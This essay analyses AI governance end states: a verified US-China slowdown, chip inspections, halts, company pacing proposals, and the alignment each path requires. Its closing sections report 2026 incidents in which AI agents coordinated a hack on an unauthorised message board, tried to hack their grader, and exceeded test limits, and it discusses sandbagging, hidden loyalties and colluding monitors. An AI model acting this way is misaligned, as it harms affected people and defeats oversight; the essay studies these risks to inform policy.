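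- Spread AI widely. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep progress reversible. Developers improve AI mainly by using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm.

Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the first two principles bring about the third. If nobody has an intelligence explosion and everyone can read the leader's research, the others will catch up. Transparency would also make it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model, since rival engineers could see how its developers trained it.

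From 2030 to 2035, the Consortium keeps raising a cap that applies equally to America and China. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the cap. Copies of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. By 2040, researchers are confident enough to give AIs some powers that people can't take back, and to start moving carefully towards superintelligence.

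The exact date matters less than whether alignment is solved. Alexander writes that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until 2100, and Kokotajlo would also continue the pause until alignment is solved. Even during the slowdown, the American economy in the story grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute finds this close to fantasy. But if Pethokoukis is right, AI is less transformative than the authors fear, and the deal is less urgent.

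### Counting the chips

The deal relies on advanced AI needing huge numbers of special chips that only a few factories make, so neither government has to trust the other. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. The count starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, it covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

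About 1 percent of the chips sold can't be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers. Inspectors find half of these using satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest. Meanwhile, each country's inspectors visit the other's data centres and install devices that show whether the chips there are running existing models or training new ones.

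The cost would be small. Rodriguez and Cox estimate less than $10 billion for the initial equipment, and between 0.1 and 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. It is less certain that the equipment will be ready in time. Alexander expects engineers to need one or two years, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. For a president to make this deal in 2029, someone would need to be building the equipment now.

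### Mutually assured compute destruction

A successful deal would also create a new danger. Companies would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with far more chips. The thresholds in the story imply that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the count begins. By 2034 it has 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. An intelligence explosion could then happen much faster than the one the deal prevented.

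Under a proposal for "mutually assured compute destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where each country would struggle to defend them against the other. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. A later summary of the plan suggests self-destruct switches for the same purpose.

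Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are countries with interests of their own, and that valuable, exposed data centres are tempting targets for a surprise seizure and might be hastily destroyed in a false alarm. One can reply that this would destroy machines, not people. But in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035, and the chips that existed before the deal are less than half a percent of the 2034 total. Destroying the chips made since the deal would stop most factories and many hospitals. The threat of such damage might deter both sides from breaking the deal, but it would also make a mistake disastrous.

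### The other plans and their odds

The six authors compare Plan A with four other courses America might take. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated how each would turn out if America tried it from early 2029, and five of the six estimated how likely each is to happen. Hamamoto collects the figures, which include a variant, C+, in which the government rather than a company imposes the delay. The third column gives the time from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that could take over the world.

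| Plan | What America does | Time available | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
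| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Included in "other" |

In Plan B, the president merges the main American laboratories and leads a coalition against China. Cyberattacks turn into physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing decisions to AI and going to war. The authors also worry that a real government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

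In Plan C, the leading company pauses reluctantly, but its rivals catch up and the pause ends within months. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under this plan at about 70 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent.

Plan D is roughly what is happening now. Larsen gives it a 50 percent chance, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30 percent each, Greenblatt 28 percent and Lifland 25 percent, and all five consider it the most likely course. Under Plan D, AI makes software research five times as fast in early 2030 and 10,000 times as fast a year later. Safety researchers get the equivalent of 200 years of one person's work, compared with a million years under Plan A.

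Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, and Kokotajlo gave somewhat different ones in the interview. He put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of total catastrophe even if it does at about 15 percent. The figures are still useful for comparing what advocates might achieve. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points (0.10 × 47). Moving 25 points from D to C+ would raise it by 5 (0.25 × 20). A national law that is much easier to pass could therefore do as much good as a treaty that almost certainly won't happen.

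In August 2026 the authors moved in this direction themselves, writing that it may be best to start with American regulation and extend it to other countries later. They suggest, among other things, that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a better model every three months, its automated research would always use a model three generations old, which would weaken the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion.

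### The case for a halt

MIRI wants development to stop much sooner. Its researchers argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence while understanding very little about how their systems work. Since a failure of alignment could kill everyone, they have drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely. Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban is similar.

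MIRI's researchers acknowledge that under a halt, people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, America would give up its technological lead, investors would lose money, and inspectors might learn secrets. Governments could also abuse some of the powers needed to enforce the halt. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

A halt is also simpler than Plan A. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was training a powerful new model, but they wouldn't have to decide every few months whether a slightly better one was safe. The AI Futures Project recognises this and says a halt, which it calls Plan S, might turn out to be better than Plan A. Under Plan S, existing models stay in use and companies move their chips from training to serving customers, so people can use about twice as much AI as before. Research into better algorithms becomes as taboo as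 human cloning.

The authors still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have made less progress on alignment by then, since they would have had only older models to study. Hidden projects would also matter more. A secret data centre with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage while everyone else is improving, but it might put that country ahead if everyone else had stopped.

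Readers also disagree in the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*. One considers it abhorrent to hand control to AI in little more than a decade and wants to campaign for a halt instead. Another replies that a ban on all progress can't last for millennia, so people would eventually face the same choice again. Both could be right, since Plan A's supervised AIs are a gamble if alignment is likely to take 50 years, and a halt is a gamble if a treaty is likely to last only ten.

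### What the companies propose

Some of the people running the race now say they want it to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the Hugging Face incident. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

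Amodei proposes three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

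Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and wants America to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

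Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages other companies to race too. Another problem is that a bargain with China would be unequal, because a speed limit alone lengthens the leader's lead in time and export controls would lengthen it further.

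OpenAI prefers a series of limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive disadvantage. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

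The suggested measure for a cap is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gave it a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4. The cap might forbid training any model that scored below a certain number on an agreed set of texts.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of pacing would have to make up for them. Developers measure the score after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to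 do things such as solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the cap could spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and get a far more capable model with the same score.

Combining perplexity with other measurements, as Pachocki had proposed, would partly close this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last may be the easiest to limit. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading laboratories spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this share to around 10 percent would slow the race considerably.

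Outsiders must be able to check the numbers behind any of these limits, and the first attempts show how difficult that is. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That concern is reasonable for a company in a race, but a Chinese official deciding whether to slow down would want to see that evidence. Plan A makes nearly all research public for this reason.

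### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than the companies propose. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

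Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

None of this slows AI development yet. Nobody has agreed to count chips, admit inspectors or limit a training run, and a government can promise human control while racing as fast as it can. But the incident channel could be useful because it at least gives officials on each side someone to call. Kokotajlo expects a working deal to resemble American-Soviet cooperation during the Second World War, when officials who distrusted one another stayed in constant contact, more than a treaty that leaders sign before going home.

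### Whether China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They also say that nobody can verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They want America to go as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing.

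The point about inspections is a good objection to limiting what people use AI for, but a much weaker one to Plan A, in which inspectors count chips and check whether anyone is training a new model. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. If America can trace them well enough to keep them out of China, it can use many of the same records to check China's declarations. Smugglers who can get around those records would make export controls less effective too. Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky, citing a case in which three men in Singapore allegedly misled sellers about where servers with restricted chips were going.

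China would still have advantages that smugglers lack. It makes some of its own chips, and its security services could help hide them. The AI Futures Project therefore assumes that some cheating will succeed. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one reader cites its median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is enormous by today's standards, but by 2034 it would be 1/40,000 of the world's total. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

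Better algorithms could shorten that time. The same reader estimates that a human brain needs about as much computing power as one H100 provides, so if researchers learned to make AI as efficient as a brain, the secret project could run more than a million minds. Transparency would make this worse, because a hidden laboratory could read everyone else's published methods. Plan A tries to limit the problem by favouring bigger data centres over better algorithms, since secret projects can't use the extra chips. But it can't stop people from thinking of better algorithms, and Alexander accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no deal of this kind can work.

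### Whether both sides would keep wanting it

Friedman thinks the politics are harder than the inspections. Plan A appeals to China because it gives Chinese companies the leader's algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If America kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Good monitoring can show that both sides are keeping an agreement, but it doesn't give either side a reason to want one. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a consortium that inspects their military projects.

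The best reply is that a lead is worth less if the leader is likely to lose control of its AI. An American president who believed Lifland's figures would expect a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover by racing and a 72 percent chance by agreeing to Plan A, so giving up a seven-month lead would be worthwhile. A president who thought racing was 95 percent safe would probably refuse, and no design for an inspection device would change that, though another Hugging Face incident might.

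Companies face a similar choice. A rule that lets nobody pass the current leaders would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from newcomers, and Amodei promises that American companies could keep their commercial advantage under a coordinated slowdown. These protections make the leaders more willing to accept limits, but they also give everyone else a reason to suspect the leaders' motives. Plan A avoids this suspicion by letting dozens of companies catch up, which gives the leaders less reason to support it.

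Even a deal that everyone wanted in 2029 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and any changes in Beijing. Friedman cites the paper's own estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6 percent a year, which gives the deal slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact until 2040. If it failed in 2035, both sides might destroy their new chips, but everyone would still have five years of published research.

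Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, limited inspections of civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats domestic regulation as more promising than an international agreement, though it notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Kokotajlo now wants America to regulate its companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If he is wrong, Chinese models would catch up and keep improving, and America would find out within months and could speed up again.

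## What alignment each end state requires

The value of a slowdown depends partly on how well aligned AI must be for the alternatives to work. A government that intends to dominate needs trustworthy AI within months, while two governments that slow down can put off most of the alignment problem for years. The end states differ in whom the AI has to obey, how often it can fail, how soon it has to be ready, and who must be able to check it.

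| End state | Aligned to whom | How reliably | By when | Who must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The winning government | Almost perfectly, at the first serious use | Before the lead runs out | The winner, mostly in secret |
| Coalition governance | The members' joint decisions | Well enough that no member fears a hidden loyalty | Before members give up their own projects | Every member |
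| Standoff | Each holder's own government | Well enough that none of several systems fails | When each holder gets it, including the last | Each holder, and ideally its rivals |
| Negotiated slowdown | The present operators, at first | Well enough for present uses at first, almost perfectly by the end | Before the limits come off | Chip inspectors at first, then scientists from both sides |

### Dominance allows one attempt

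Suppose America sends a million copies of an AGI into Chinese military networks, and each copy has a one in a million chance of ignoring an order to stop. If the copies fail independently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one keeps going. One copy inside a nuclear command system would be enough to start a war. But copies of the same model would probably fail together, so it is more likely that either they all stop or a great many don't.

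The leader could rehearse in a simulation, but an AI that recognises a simulation may behave differently in the real attack.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how much a lead would reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. In a response to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put the overall chance of a takeover at around 40 percent. If Anthropic had a three-month lead to spend on caution, he thought the chance would still be perhaps 20 percent. He thought it would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, but he gave no figure and thinks that scenario unlikely.

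Greenblatt's reason is that AI could very quickly become far more capable than the models on which researchers developed their safety methods. People might not understand what such an AI was doing even after a long investigation, so they couldn't correct it. AI might help improve the safety methods, but three months leaves little time for that.

A leader with more chips could try to gain time for safety work. If America had ten times China's computing power, it could match China's work on capabilities with a tenth of its chips and use the rest for safety. Greenblatt expects this to help moderately. Once AI is doing the research, progress may be so fast that cutting the computing power used for it by a factor of five or ten gains little time. China could also steal the results, because American companies' security is still weak.

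Secrecy makes safety checks worse. A project that has to keep its methods from China can't show its evidence to many outsiders, so the people who judge whether the AI is safe will mostly be people who want to use it.

### A coalition needs loyalty that its members can verify

A coalition's AI has to be loyal to a procedure. In Forethought's joint project, six of the nine founders would have to approve a major decision, so the AI should refuse to help with one that only the American president has approved. An AI that did whatever its engineers wanted would help anyway if the engineers were American and took the president's side.

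Members would also worry about hidden loyalties, and given the experiment by Marks and colleagues, each would want its own auditors to see the weights and training data. Several suspicious auditors would be more likely to find a hidden loyalty than one, especially if they used different methods. Four independent teams that each had a 75 percent chance of finding it would all miss it only once in 256 attempts. If they all relied on the same method, they might all miss it one time in four.

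METR's list of what investigators need after an AI incident shows roughly how much access this would take. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. For a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. A Japanese auditor with this much access to an American model would learn a lot about how to build one.

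There is a modest precedent for rivals accepting the same examiner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. But all four are American, and none was deciding whether to give up its own AI based on the result.

### A standoff needs every project to be safe

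In a standoff, each government needs its own AI to obey it and its rivals' AIs to obey those rivals. Suppose four projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins the whole world. The chance that all four avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 34 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, each project would have to reduce its own risk to about 2.6 percent.

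If one project with a 10 percent risk replaces the four, the chance of disaster falls from 34 percent to 10. If having nobody to race makes the project careful enough to halve its risk, the chance falls to 5 percent. Even a careless project with a 30 percent risk would be slightly safer than the four together. This is one of the best arguments for having a single project, but it covers only accidents and leaves out the dangers of concentrating power and of a war to shut down the other three.

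The four projects' failures probably wouldn't be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. If a single flaw in those methods caused all the risk, either all four projects would fail or none would, and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent. If there were a 5 percent chance of a flaw that ruined all four, and separate causes brought each project's risk up to 10 percent, the chance of disaster would be about 23 percent.

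Shared flaws lower the risk in this calculation only because it assumes that one failure ruins everyone. If any one safe AI could protect the world from the unsafe ones, disaster would require all four to fail. With independent failures, the chance of that is one in 10,000. With a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw, it is about 5 percent, or 500 times as high. Variety among AI projects therefore greatly reduces the risk of disaster unless a single failure is fatal, in which case it increases the risk.

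By the same arithmetic, a government has a selfish reason to share safety methods. If America made its project perfectly safe while the other three kept their independent 10 percent risks, the chance of disaster would still be 27 percent. If America found a method that only halved each project's risk but persuaded all four projects to use it, the chance would be about 19 percent.

A standoff that prevents superintelligence requires less alignment. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any attempt to hand AI research over to AI. As long as that worked, each government would only have to control AI that was not improving itself.

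### A slowdown can put off the hardest part

A slowdown requires the least alignment at first. While companies use existing models or slightly better ones, a failure is more likely to cost money than to end the world. Inspectors can count chips and look for forbidden training runs without knowing any model's goals.

If AI does much of the alignment research, as it would under Plan A, the alignment requirement rises well before the limits are lifted. An AI whose goals conflicted with human control of its successors could deliberately do slightly worse work across thousands of experiments, so that no single result looked suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, calls this diffuse sandbagging and treats it as a separate route to catastrophe. Researchers who missed it might end the slowdown while relying on unsound alignment methods.

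For a slowdown to end in superintelligence, scientists from both countries would have to agree that a far more capable AI was safe. Such a slowdown therefore needs nearly the same alignment as the other end states, but it gives people longer to achieve it.

### Three strategies and two unknowns

Nobody knows how hard alignment is or how much time is left to solve it. In 2024, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke asked which strategy would be best under different assumptions about both. They compared three, which they called cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium.

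Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers then use their AI to protect everyone, for example by fixing software flaws before anyone can exploit them. This strategy could lead to a coalition or to a well-regulated balance among several powers. Strategic advantage is a bid for dominance in which America or a small alliance takes control of its AI laboratories, at least in practice, and races to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium stops development above a certain level until people know how to continue safely.

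Martin and colleagues grade the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as ways to detect deception inside a model. At levels 8 to 10, they need fundamentally new ideas, or the problem has no solution. The columns below show the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker on any economically or scientifically relevant task.

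| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strong oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Usually a moratorium | Cooperative development |

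If alignment is hard and time is short, it doesn't matter who builds the AI, because nobody could control it. If researchers have more than 20 years, they might find a safer way to build AI, and a moratorium now could come too early. If alignment is easy but time is short, the greater worry is that criminals and hostile states will get powerful AI before anyone has built defences. That is a reason to put it under one government's control.

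The table leaves out how likely each strategy is to be adopted. Martin and colleagues consider cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. They add that a government can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by tightening the rules, while strategic advantage is very difficult to abandon once it has set off an arms race. That favours starting with cooperation if there is time to change course. But if AGI is expected within five years, the left-hand column applies. Cooperative development is not among the preferred strategies there, and the choice depends mainly on how hard alignment is.

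One reader objected that nobody knows this. The reader argued that because failed alignment is so much worse than a delay, even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium. The reader added that strategic advantage also requires confidence that your side will win the race and use its victory well.

Some invented numbers show how strong the objection is. Suppose that without a moratorium, the chance of disaster is 2 percent if alignment is easy and 80 percent if it is hard, and that with a moratorium that is certain to hold, the chance is 5 percent in both cases. The moratorium is then the better choice if the chance that alignment is hard is more than about 4 percent.

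According to the defence of the analysis, allowing for uncertainty would probably make a moratorium look better than it does in the table, but a half-successful moratorium would be the worst of all worlds if alignment is achievable, because a careful developer could lose its lead to a careless one. Suppose a failed moratorium raises the risk from 2 to 10 percent if alignment is easy, and from 80 to 90 percent if it is hard. A moratorium with an even chance of holding is then worth trying only if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 14 percent. If the moratorium has a one in five chance of holding, the threshold is 50 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that alignment is hard should therefore support the first moratorium and oppose the second. The case for a moratorium depends on whether inspections and politics would allow it to hold, as well as on how dangerous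 AI is.

### Obedient AI and good AI

Intent alignment can prevent loss of control, because an AI that has it will stop when its operators tell it to. But it doesn't make the operators any better, and an army of AIs that never refuse an order makes it easier to seize power at home.

If superintelligence obeys its operators, nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control. Suppose safety research raised the chance of intent alignment from 50 to 80 percent, and that every failure of alignment meant loss of control. The chance of losing control would fall from 50 to 20 percent, while the chance of rule by a tiny group would rise from about 12 to 18 percent. The combined risk would fall from about 62 to 38 percent. On these numbers, intent alignment is well worth having, but the greater danger of tyranny offsets about a fifth of what it gains by preventing loss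 of control.

A value-aligned AI would refuse to help the tyrant. Current models may be closer to this than people expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) said that if Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and a typical person could each think their wishes through under ideal conditions, he would probably rather see Claude's fulfilled. He wrote this in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and was still very worried about future models.

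If people rely on an AI's values, they may be unable to correct them. An AI that cared slightly too much about preventing accidents might ban cars and refuse to let anyone change its mind, because more people would then die on the roads. An obedient AI with the same opinion would give its advice and let people keep driving.

An AI needs value alignment once nobody can give it sensible orders and make it follow them. Under dominance, this may happen early, because if the president lets the AI design the settlement after a victory, no rival power could overrule the result. In a slowdown, it happens when people give AIs powers that they can't take back. A coalition or a standoff could rely on intent alignment for longer, because several governments can still refuse one another. But those governments may still hand decisions to AIs if events move too fast for people to follow.

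Before that point, an AI that obeys except in a few specified cases, such as an order to cancel an election, would be a reasonable compromise. Developers would have to get its values right only for those cases, and auditors could test each case separately.

### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 involved no dictator or superintelligence, yet they show how far developers are from reliable intent alignment. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the hack, which lasted several days. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there.

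Amodei points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Plans in which AIs monitor other AIs depend on the monitors reporting misbehaviour, but in this incident the agents helped one another misbehave. They all belonged to one company, so a monitor from a rival company might be less willing to join in. That possibility is a reason to use several companies' models as monitors, but it is unproven.

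In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

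Anthropic found three of these incidents when it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth from a test in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. A company can search its records after a test and apologise to the people affected, but a government would be in a much worse position if it learned in August what its AI had done to a Chinese missile base in January.

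In another test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a simulated network, deliberately giving it internet access and switching off its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary office work. But a sabotage campaign would also require an AI to hack with those safeguards off, and its operators would have to trust it to attack only the permitted targets.

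Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months.

### What outside checkers could conclude

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has missed. If they did, it thinks catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that models may know they are being tested more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

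Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tested this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker in examples withheld from the public version than in the published evidence.

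The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators much closer access, which Amodei compares to how bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

A safety argument that depends on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's related early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data, but reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to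 combine it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verification is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests, and most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators. That would greatly help a coalition or a slowdown, but a country racing for dominance would treat much of the same evidence as secret.

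### What is out of reach for now

On this evidence, safe dominance is out of reach for now. A country might still defeat its rivals, but it would be relying on methods that METR doesn't trust to rule out misalignment in much weaker models. Its AI would have to be capable enough to disarm a nuclear power, so limited capability would no longer keep people safe. Even if AI soon does alignment research much faster than people, as a defender of racing may argue, the leader would have to finish and check that research within a lead of a few months, and evaluators can't yet agree on how to interpret the evidence about current models.

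A coalition can't safely run a superintelligence together either, because its members have no reliable way to prove that the AI is loyal to all of them. They could still share chips, inspect one another's data centres and set common rules for current models, since none of these requires knowing what an AI intends.

A lasting standoff among several superintelligences is the hardest end state to reach, unless a safe AI could contain an unsafe one. Each holder would have to solve alignment, which none has done. The public evidence is mostly about American companies, and Washington knows much less about how often a Chinese laboratory's agents misbehave. Beijing may not know either if nobody has searched the transcripts. A standoff that keeps everyone below superintelligence is more realistic, although more incidents like the one at Hugging Face could destabilize it if a government mistook a runaway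 agent for an enemy attack.

Only the opening stage of a slowdown could work with the alignment that developers have now. Its safety would depend on keeping AI from becoming much more capable, and limited capability is also the main reason METR gives for thinking the present risk is low. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so they have begun a small part of the slowdown without a treaty. Ending a slowdown by building superintelligence is as far out of reach as the other plans for building it. Before the limits were lifted, researchers would need methods that could detect a dangerous AI before it acted, and both governments would need to see enough of the evidence to believe the result.
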